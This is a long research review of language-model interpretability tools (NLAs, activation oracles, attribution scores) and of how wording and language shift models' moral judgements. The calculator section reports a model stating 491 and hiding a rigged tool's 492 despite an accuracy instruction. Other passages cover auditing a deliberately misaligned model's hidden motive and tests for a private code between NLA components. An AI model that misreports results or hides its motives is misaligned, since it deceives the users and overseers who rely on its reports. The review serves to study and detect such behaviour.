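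Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief that affected the model's choice of number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a weaker interpretation. The direction carries the content of the edit, so adding it may work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The result would then show that the activation can affect the choice, but not whether the activation represents a belief, the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

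The behaviour was also fragile. The share of even answers changed with the size of the reward and other small details of the prompt, and the experiment apparently couldn't be replicated through Anthropic's public interface.

### A calculator that returned 492

An attribution graph supported the NLA in a third case. The user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had secretly rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different answer, despite an instruction in its system prompt to report results accurately.

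The explanations suggested the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers therefore thought the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

The attribution graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the original problem, and another for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the reported answer, but the first contributed more. The graph doesn't depend on the verbalizer's text, so it is useful support for the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test the interpretation of the references to deception.

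### Sorting true statements from false ones

NLAs often produce false statements about the text the model has just processed. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Zhang and Turner quote accuracy figures of 64% for that NLA's claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about named people or things, and 24% for claims about details.

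The NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models did worse. Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. Yet another language model, shown only an explanation, picked the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore reliably identify a text while getting most of the details wrong. In one example, the text gave a musician's stage name and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text gave a real name, but offered several invented ones.

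Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recurred across the NLA's explanations were more likely to be true. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations for the earlier ones. The reconstructor gave a weaker signal. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

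These results favour trusting the references to Russian, because they concern a broad theme and recurred throughout the conversation. But the researchers could test whether repetition indicates accuracy only for claims that can be checked against the text. Repetition may be a less reliable sign for claims about the model's reasoning. The same verbalizer reads every activation, and neighbouring activations tend to be similar, so it could repeat the same mistake.

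Another approach is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the verbalizer's claims against the text and added its score to the reward. Using this reward for only the last 50 rounds of training made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but mainly by becoming vague. For example, an explanation that had named particular kinds of music became one about "alternative music style considerations".

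### Tests for a private code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code in which the choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations in ways that should preserve their meaning but disrupt a code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow with further training. Condensing them to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but this also removes information any reader could have used. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of a code.

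Denamganaï tested two of the released NLAs by giving their explanations to a reconstructor from a different NLA, which couldn't have learned a private code with the verbalizer. For the Qwen NLA, the outside reconstructor did as well as the original. For the Gemma NLA, the original did better on some tests, so its verbalizer and reconstructor probably shared some private conventions.

Even without a code, the explanations were a poor guide to details. Denamganaï wrote short, true descriptions of about 95 conversations and made up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two facts. A language model then had to pick out the true one. On a scale where 0% means the evidence didn't help and 100% is a perfect result, the model scored 12% with the Qwen explanations, about 25% with the Gemma ones, and 92 to 100% with the conversation itself. The Qwen explanations were much better for telling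 which conversation a description belonged to, with scores of 58 to 74% depending on how they were used.

### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations along with a question, such as "Is the user a native English speaker?", and answers in plain language. Unlike an NLA, it has no reconstructor, and the question determines what it describes. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the system prompt behind a conversation. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text or give the words just before or after the activations.

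The oracles could also find information that was not in the prompt. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals. But oracles often guess wrong, and their answers rarely indicate uncertainty.

As with NLAs, repetition helps. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only about a fifth of the cases met that threshold. They also warn that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could.

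With an oracle, the researchers would have needed to suspect that the user's first language mattered before they could ask about it. Their question would also have suggested an answer, so a "yes" would have been weaker evidence than an explanation that mentioned Russian unprompted.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Both tools have helped uncover behaviour that researchers planted. Anthropic reports, for example, that an AI auditor with an NLA found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12 to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

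*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent did no better when it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

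The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The researchers answered this kind of causal question directly by swapping "vodka" for "champagne" and running the edited prompt, instead of trying to predict its effect.

Some of the information missing from the NLA's explanations is in the activations. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then removed the hint to see whether it had determined the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

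## Moral dilemmas whose answers change with the wording

Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" tested whether one word in a prompt was necessary for an answer in Russian. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) applied the same kind of test to moral dilemmas by renaming the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the dilemmas' content. Four language models changed between 20% and 53% of their answers.

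The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one scenario, the car can either drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three younger passengers. A program generates thousands of these scenarios by varying details such as the number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status of the potential victims.

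Kazuhiro Takemoto had already given the scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). He measured each preference as the difference between the probabilities of sparing each side. A model that spares the humans in 80% of the scenarios with humans against pets, and the pets in 20%, scores 0.6, about the same as people. He concluded that the models mostly shared human preferences, such as saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but were more uncompromising.

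### A preference produced by a label

Oh and Demberg first repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got almost the same preferences. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all its measured preferences reversed. The reversal was odd because a model that always answers "(B)" isn't responding to who dies, so its measured preferences should have been zero.

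The explanation was a fault in the program that generated the scenarios. When it set humans against pets, the first option favoured the pets about three times out of four. A model that always chose the same option would therefore seem to prefer pets or humans, depending on which option it chose. The program never swapped the options for passengers and pedestrians, so any preference for a label looked like a preference for one of the groups.

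The researchers corrected the program and tested more models. Two versions of OLMo chose "Case 2" 96% and 99% of the time and showed hardly any preference on many of the dimensions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had several clear preferences, but many of these preferences differed substantially from those in the earlier study.

They then gave four open models the corrected scenarios in 16 wordings, using eight prompt formats, each with both pairs of labels. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that differed from those to the original prompt.

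| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Options in the opposite order | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Two bars between sections | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| "Better for you", not "for autonomous driving" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |

When the two options swapped places, Mistral usually picked the same label as before, so it chose the opposite outcome 78% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 wordings for only 12.6% of the scenarios, and the other models did so for 1.3% or less.

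Some of these changes are probably random. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so they would sometimes answer an identical prompt differently, and Oh and Demberg don't report how often. The mildest rewording gives a rough upper limit on these random changes, since it should change at least as many answers as repeating the prompt would. For Mistral that limit is 6%, far below the 38% for new labels. But for Llama 3 8B it is 28%, so chance could account for most of the 36%.

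### Indifference or a failure of reasoning

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld, and that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. The fault in the scenarios is a strong reason to reject the earlier preference scores, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion about moral reasoning.

As a check, the researchers used scenarios in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B chose the option that killed nobody 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters, so it could do the task. But its accuracy fell to 79% on the one wording of the 16 that lists option (B) before option (A), and Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. The low agreement across all 16 wordings is therefore partly due to the models' trouble with an unusual format.

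Some preferences were also much more stable than others. For each dimension, the researchers took about 1,000 scenarios in which the two groups differed only on that dimension, and compared the answers to three wordings at a time. They counted a scenario as flipped unless all three answers agreed. Answering by coin toss would give a flip rate of 75%, because three tosses agree only a quarter of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average rate was 70% when the choice was between men and women, 59% for young against old, 22% for more lives against fewer, and 16% for humans against pets. Five of the seven rewordings flipped only 4 to 7% of the choices between humans and pets.

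This model therefore had a fairly stable preference for humans over pets, and almost none between men and women. Many people would say indifference between men and women is right here. A model with no preference still has to name an option when the prompt demands one, and the label may then determine which one it names. Reporting those choices as the model's values would be a mistake, but they don't show that it can't reason about morality.

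### Dividing an answer among the words

Replacing only the label in a prompt shows that the label affected the answer, but does not measure the effect of the other words. Attribution methods give every word a score. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that displays these scores as a heatmap. In the heatmap for "The capital of France is", "France" has the highest score.

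The simplest method leaves out one word at a time. Suppose a prompt describes an act as "not wrong", and we measure how much these two words change the logit of "acceptable". The numbers are invented:

| Words in the prompt | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "wrong" | −3 |
| "not wrong" | 2 |

Removing only "not" from the full phrase lowers the logit by 5, and removing only "wrong" lowers it by 3. These effects add up to 8, although the two words together raised the logit by only 2. Each removal also removes the effect of combining the words, so the sum counts that effect twice.

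Cao, Pan and colleagues found in *Does Question Really Matter?* that models beat chance on multiple-choice tests even without the questions. A correct answer on such a test therefore doesn't show that the model used the question.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. They treat the words as players who join a team one at a time, and average each word's contribution over every possible order. If "not" joins first, it contributes −1 and "wrong" then contributes 3, taking the total from −1 to 2. If "wrong" joins first, it contributes −3 and "not" contributes 5. The averages are 2 for "not" and 0 for "wrong", which add up to the correct total of 2. For $n$ words, the value of word $i$ is

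$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other words, $|S|$ is the number of words in the set, and $v(S)$ is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. A prompt of 20 words already has more than a million sets, so programs estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

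In the example, "wrong" gets a score of 0, even though deleting it from "not wrong" lowers the logit by 3. The score averages the word's negative effect on its own with its positive effect after "not", so a score of 0 doesn't mean the word has no effect.

Integrated gradients, which researchers also use to rank a model's components, can score words without deleting any. Here the averaging runs along a straight line from a baseline, often an embedding of all zeros, to the real embedding:

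$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output, $x_i$ is one number in the prompt's embeddings, $x'_i$ is its baseline value, and $\alpha$ is the position along the line. A token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

For example, let $F = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs moving from 0 to 1. At the end point, the gradient for each input is 1, which suggests a total effect of 2, although the output rose by only 1. Along the line, each gradient equals $\alpha$, which averages 0.5, so the scores correctly add up to 1. However, the result depends on the baseline, and most points on the line don't correspond to any real word. The method also requires gradients, which companies don't provide for most commercial models.

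### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. They are also linear, so if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, no complete and linear method can reliably beat random guessing at determining how the output responds to small changes in the actual input.

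Suppose a model has one input, which goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, and its output also goes from 0 to 1. Completeness requires the input to get a score of 1. The output may have risen steadily, in which case a slight further increase in the input would raise it. Or it may have risen to 3 and then started falling, in which case the same increase would lower it. The score is 1 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which effect the increase would have.

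The theorems show that a word's score is not, in general, enough to predict what would happen if someone changed the word. The scores may still be useful for a particular model, which may behave more simply than the class as a whole. The theorems also don't undermine the direct test, which is to change the word and run the model again. Oh and Demberg's substitutions do this, so they are better evidence than a heatmap would be that labels affect moral judgements.

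Heatmaps can also be difficult to use. In Eidt and Feldhus's study, 18 computer science students gave the attribution heatmap the lowest ease-of-use score of the features they rated, a median of 3 out of 5.

### A bias towards "no" and towards doing nothing

Labels are an artificial feature of tests, but anyone who asks a chatbot for advice has to choose a wording. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied two ways the wording affects the advice. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group.

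In one dilemma, you hate your job, but it helps many people. Answering "no" means staying if the question is "Do you quit?" but quitting if the question is "Do you stay?" A model that answers "no" to both questions is biased towards the word "no". A model that stays under both phrasings may be biased towards inaction, or it may be choosing the option that helps more people. To tell these two explanations apart, the researchers also needed dilemmas in which helping others required a change.

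The researchers found both biases. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that when the altruistic choice meant carrying on as before, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average. When it required action, the models chose it about half the time. People chose it about half the time in both situations.

A later experiment used everyday conflicts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers worded the question in two ways, asking either about doing something or about not doing it. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two versions, and the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

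To look for the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong biases towards answering "no" and towards inaction. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) quotes Maier as saying that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour caused the biases.

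The comparison with the pretrained version alone would be weak evidence, because a model that answered almost at random would also show little bias. Centaur strengthens the case by showing that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably produce these biases. But the comparison covers one family of models, and the versions differ in far more than a few training examples. Nobody removed the suspected examples and retrained the chatbot, as Goodfire did for harmful compliance, so it is still unclear which part of the fine-tuning caused the biases.

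*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found the preference for "no" outside moral dilemmas. The models leaned towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing, although Braun had expected them to agree too readily, as people often do in surveys. Changing neutral A/B questions in English to yes/no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

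### Separating the word from the verdict in newer models

All the models in these studies are now old. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 20 dilemmas taken almost entirely from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Counting each model's different reasoning settings separately, there were 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials. Every configuration showed at least one bias related to the form of the answer.

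A model may answer "no" to a yes/no question because of the word itself, its position in the instruction, or the verdict it expresses. To distinguish these explanations, Huang asked the model whether it approved of an action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed the action. He also varied whether the instruction said "yes or no" or "no or yes".

The basic measure is the probability that the model's answer supports the action when "yes" means support, minus that probability when "no" means support. A consistent model scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.908 when "yes" came first and about −0.484 when "no" came first. The average, −0.696, measures the model's bias towards the word "no", separate from its position, because each word comes first equally often. Half the difference, −0.212, measures the effect of position,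 which here was a bias towards whichever word came last.

Huang then replaced the words with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied which letter stood for which. With letters, Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear preference for either verdict, so its bias came mostly from the words and their positions. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 on the ordinary yes/no test, but with letters it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict. It tended to answer yes both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed.

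Even this finding depended on the wording. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two complete questions, each proposing a different action, Luna's preference for the affirmative fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Meanwhile, its score on the ordinary yes/no test went from −0.08 to −0.35. A model can therefore seem consistent on one pair of questions and inconsistent on another pair meant to be equivalent.

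Huang also repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, which the Moral Machine experiments did not do. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, so random variation explains little of their bias. Luna repeated its answer only 85.6% of the time.

Reasoning before answering reduced some of the biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, and all of Opus 5's biases were small at maximum reasoning. But more reasoning hardly changed Luna's score on the yes/no test. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the position bias nearly disappeared but the word bias remained.

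The biases were strongest when a model had no firm view. Huang measured each model's view separately by asking for numerical ratings of both courses of action, and then fitted the formula

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the model's view, from −1 to 1, $m$ is how far the wording shifts it, and $s$ is how gradually the answer changes as the view does. The two signs stand for wordings that shift the view in opposite directions. If $m$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.2, a model with no view either way would favour the action 82% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other. A model with a view of 0.9 would favour it 99.8% and 95.3% of the time. The wording shifts the view by the same amount in both cases, but a test made up of easy questions, where the model's view is strong, would hardly detect it.

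Finally, Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the responses. In 97.5% of 23,035 responses, both classifiers judged that the model had committed to a course of action. These decisions correlated well with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). The models evidently had fairly stable views on many of the dilemmas, but the yes/no format had obscured those views.

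Oh and Demberg cite similar findings on political questions. Ceron and colleagues (2024) found that models' political leanings were inconsistent, particularly on migration, economic liberalism and financial policy, and that the models had trouble with negated statements.

### People are inconsistent too

One reply is that people's moral judgements also depend on framing. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man in front of it. People are much less willing to push the man than to divert the trolley, and *A moral Turing test* reports that older GPT models reproduce this difference. But many philosophers think that using a man's body to stop a trolley is morally different from diverting it, whereas nobody thinks that changing a label from "Case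 1" to "(A)" makes a moral difference.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) took 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies and gave them to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. In one, a hospital director can take his own son off a ventilator to save five other patients. When asked whether this was acceptable, 55.5% of people and both models said yes. In another, the patient was a young man who was not the director's son, and people and models rated each of three options from 1 to 7. About half of the people or more, depending on the language they used, gave the lowest rating to taking him off the ventilator. ChatGPT rated it 2 and Claude rated it 4.

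People and ChatGPT thus seemed more willing to sacrifice a son than a stranger. The more likely explanation is the change of format, or the less direct alternative in the second scenario, but the two versions differ in too many ways to be sure. The models also seem to have answered each question only once, so we can't tell whether they were as divided as the people were.

The comparison with people works best for the bias towards inaction, which both people and models show, though it is stronger in the models. It works less well for yes/no questions, where Cheung and colleagues tested both and found a much larger effect in the models. For labels, Oh and Demberg assume that people would be largely unaffected, but they didn't test any. If people turned out to be equally inconsistent, that would be a reason to doubt their answers too, rather than to rely on the model's.

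### Prediction, consistency and trust

When Llama 2 gave a valid answer at all to a Moral Machine scenario with lettered options, it almost always answered "(B)". Knowing about this bias makes the answer easy to predict, but it doesn't make the answer a judgement about who should live.

Predictions can also fail when the developer releases a new version. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models about the trolley and footbridge dilemmas 1,000 times each. GPT-4o's answers supported diverting the trolley 41.5% of the time and never supported pushing the man. For o1-mini, released a few months later, the figures were 99.2% and 40.1%. Changing a setting can also make predictions fail. In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost all of 480 rating questions about two veterinary dilemmas when reasoning was off, and none when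 it had a fixed reasoning budget.

A model is consistent if its answer stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter. Testing this means deciding which changes those are and trying them. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models using the "Case 1" and "Case 2" prompts from Takemoto's earlier study. They found that larger open models made choices closer to people's. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, with a score of −0.7, while a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. This could be a real change of preference, but if the scenarios again tied each group to one label, a switch from favouring one label to favouring the other would produce the same result.

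Consistency isn't enough to make an answer trustworthy. A model that always saved pets over people would be perfectly consistent, but nobody should take its advice. o1-mini's 99.2% is far more uniform than GPT-4o's split, but that doesn't make it more likely to be right. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that some human biases are useful in many circumstances, so removing every bias from a model wouldn't necessarily improve its decisions.

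Agreement with people isn't sufficient either. In the Moral Machine data that Ahmad and Takemoto use as their standard, people preferred to save those of higher social status, with a score of about 0.3. A model that valued every life equally would therefore score worse on agreement with human judgement. To trust a model's advice, a user needs some reason to think that it responds to the morally important facts of the case and weighs them appropriately. Changing those facts one at a time can test whether the model responds to them, but no test of the model can settle how much weight they deserve, because that is a moral question.

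## Looking for the source of a moral judgment

A model's moral judgment can depend on the language of the question as well as its wording. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 open models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They then searched the training text of one model, OLMo 2 32B, to see whether it was repeating judgments from that text or applying something more general.

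### Verdicts in six languages

Farid and colleagues used four sets of questions. Two were originally in English and one in Chinese, and the researchers translated each into the other five languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has dilemmas in all six languages, and the answer that most annotators in that language chose counts as correct. The models had to reason step by step in the language of the question and then give a decision.

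On UniMoral, the models' weighted F1 scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Weighted F1 penalises both giving an answer when it is wrong and missing it when it is right, and a perfect score is 1. Neither translation errors nor an answer key written by English speakers can explain the gap, because UniMoral has neither problem. The models even scored slightly higher in English than in Chinese on the questions from China.

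The models may be applying values that are more common among English speakers. They may also just be worse at interpreting Hindi, because they were trained on much less of it. Guessing between two equally common answers would score about 0.5, so misread questions or unusable answers probably account for part of the 0.32.

Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label the ethical theories in the reasoning of the best-scoring model, Qwen3.5-27B. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was most common. The researchers conclude that language changes the verdict more than it changes the moral concepts behind it. But a model's stated reasons may not reflect the computation that produced its verdict, so similar reasons across languages are only weak evidence that the verdicts share a cause.

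### Overlap with the training text

Farid and colleagues looked for copying in 26,382 of OLMo 2's English responses using OLMoTrace, which finds phrases in an answer that also occur word for word in the training text. About 3.1% of the tokens were part of a match. Of these, 86% were in the step-by-step reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. The overlap was nearly the same for correct and incorrect decisions.

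The researchers take this as evidence that the model abstracts from its training text instead of reproducing it. This inference is partly justified. A model that copied whole passages of moral argument would overlap far more with its training text, and if copying helped it reach the right decision, its correct answers should contain more copied text than its incorrect ones.

But the decision is only a word or two. In a 300-token response, a three-token decision is 1% of the text, so it would contain about 1% of the matched tokens even if the matches were distributed at random. A decision as short as "permissible" also occurs in so many documents that a match couldn't show where the model learned it.

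The search settings also affect the result. Farid and colleagues capped the density of matches at 0.05 and the frequency of a matching phrase at 10,000 occurrences. The average density was about 0.031 for both correct and incorrect decisions, but without these caps, the density might be higher and the difference between correct and incorrect decisions might be larger.

More fundamentally, exact matching misses anything the model has paraphrased. Low overlap makes verbatim recitation unlikely, but the model could still be rewording a memorized opinion rather than applying a general moral rule. A better test would be to remove the texts that discuss a particular moral question, retrain the model, and see whether it still answers that question the same way.

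The matching documents often have little to do with ethics. The most frequent matches for the English responses included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, an online debate about utilitarianism and a pastor's blog, but those for the Chinese responses included an article about a restaurant's architecture and two pages on the video-game industry. It is hard to believe that OLMo 2 learned moral judgments from those last three. Farid and colleagues say that the matches don't establish that any document caused a judgment.

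They also found that most of the matching web pages were in the language of the response, and concluded that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different training text in each language. But a Spanish answer can only match text that contains the same Spanish phrases, so the search would give this result even if the model had learned all its moral concepts from English text. Influence functions don't have this limitation, as Grosse and colleagues' Korean and Turkish translations showed.

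### Directions for moral concepts

Researchers can also look for moral concepts in a model's activations without knowing which texts the concepts came from. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

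For each concern they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios. One of the scenarios for care describes a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. A further set describes breaches of social convention. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each scenario, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{care}} - \bar h_{\text{norms}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{care}} - \bar h_{\text{norms}} \rVert}$$

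This gives a direction of length 1 that points from the breaches of convention towards care. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for care and (1, 1) for convention. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text with an activation of (2, 1) then scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

To test whether the directions worked on ordinary writing, Yu and colleagues used them to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In the seven models without post-training, posts about each concern tended to score slightly higher than non-moral posts. At the layer where the separation was greatest, the authority direction in a typical model ranked a post about authority above a non-moral post about 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure was 56%, and chance would give 50%. These results suggest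 that models learn something about these concerns in pretraining, but the paper's description of the directions as "highly separable" is too strong.

The researchers then steered the models by adding or subtracting each direction at the last token of a prompt, in amounts up to a fifth of the average activation length at that layer. The prompts came from a questionnaire that asks respondents to rate moral statements from 1 to 5. If the care direction works, adding it should raise the ratings for statements about care and subtracting it should lower them. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the ratings rose roughly linearly with the amount added.

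That number is less impressive than it sounds, because Yu and colleagues steered at every layer in turn, discarded the layers without a clear rise, and reported the one with the steepest rise. A success therefore means that the method worked in at least one of several dozen layers. Like any steering result, a success also doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction.

### Moral concepts or moral vocabulary

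Yu and colleagues conclude that language models are "systems with structured moral geometries" rather than mere mimics of moral language. Their comparison of moral scenarios with conventional ones supports this to some extent. Breaking a convention also invites disapproval, so a direction that tracked only disapproval shouldn't separate the two sets. The sets were similar in length, and the moral scenarios weren't consistently more negative in tone.

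However, the sets also differ in subject. Scenarios about care tend to involve suffering, while those about authority involve people in charge. A direction could separate them by topic without representing anything about right and wrong. When the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features, many seemed to represent topics. One feature they classed under authority responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one under care responded to descriptions of low-calorie food.

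The arrangement of the directions doesn't follow the theory either. Moral Foundations Theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and in all 14, loyalty and authority were close together. Yu and colleagues suggest that training which rewards compliance brought fairness, loyalty and authority together. The three may also be close because people often write about them in the same texts.

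*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate moral content from moral vocabulary. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral issue, asks for a judgment and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of the three.

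Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. In the first group, the worse version is morally worse, such as mocking a crying child instead of comforting the child. In the second, it is worse by another standard, such as prudence or good manners. The third group doesn't involve judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers then gave these pairs to 14 models, with and without the word "morally".

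Activation patching had already identified the ten attention heads in each model that seemed most important for moral verdicts. If these heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other standards. For example, if they contributed 30% of the total effect on moral pairs and 30% on pairs about manners and prudence, the ratio of the shares would be 1. The measured ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

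The heads matter for moral judgments. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used test, removing them reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. The models therefore seem to use largely the same components to judge a theft and a rude remark.

Liga and colleagues also examined sparse autoencoder features that had seemed to be about morality. Most responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about. This is good evidence that a feature can seem to be about morality when it only detects vocabulary.

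Vocabulary doesn't explain everything, though. When the prompt asked what a pair was "a matter of", the models gave the annotators' category the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time. In eight of the models, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from one layer, or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, this weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11%.

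The two studies used different methods to find their directions, so Liga and colleagues' results don't show that Yu and colleagues' directions track only words. But they make a modest reading of the "moral geometry" more plausible, in which models can distinguish different kinds of moral and non-moral concern, and this has a small effect on their verdicts. The verdicts seem to depend mostly on components that aren't specifically moral.

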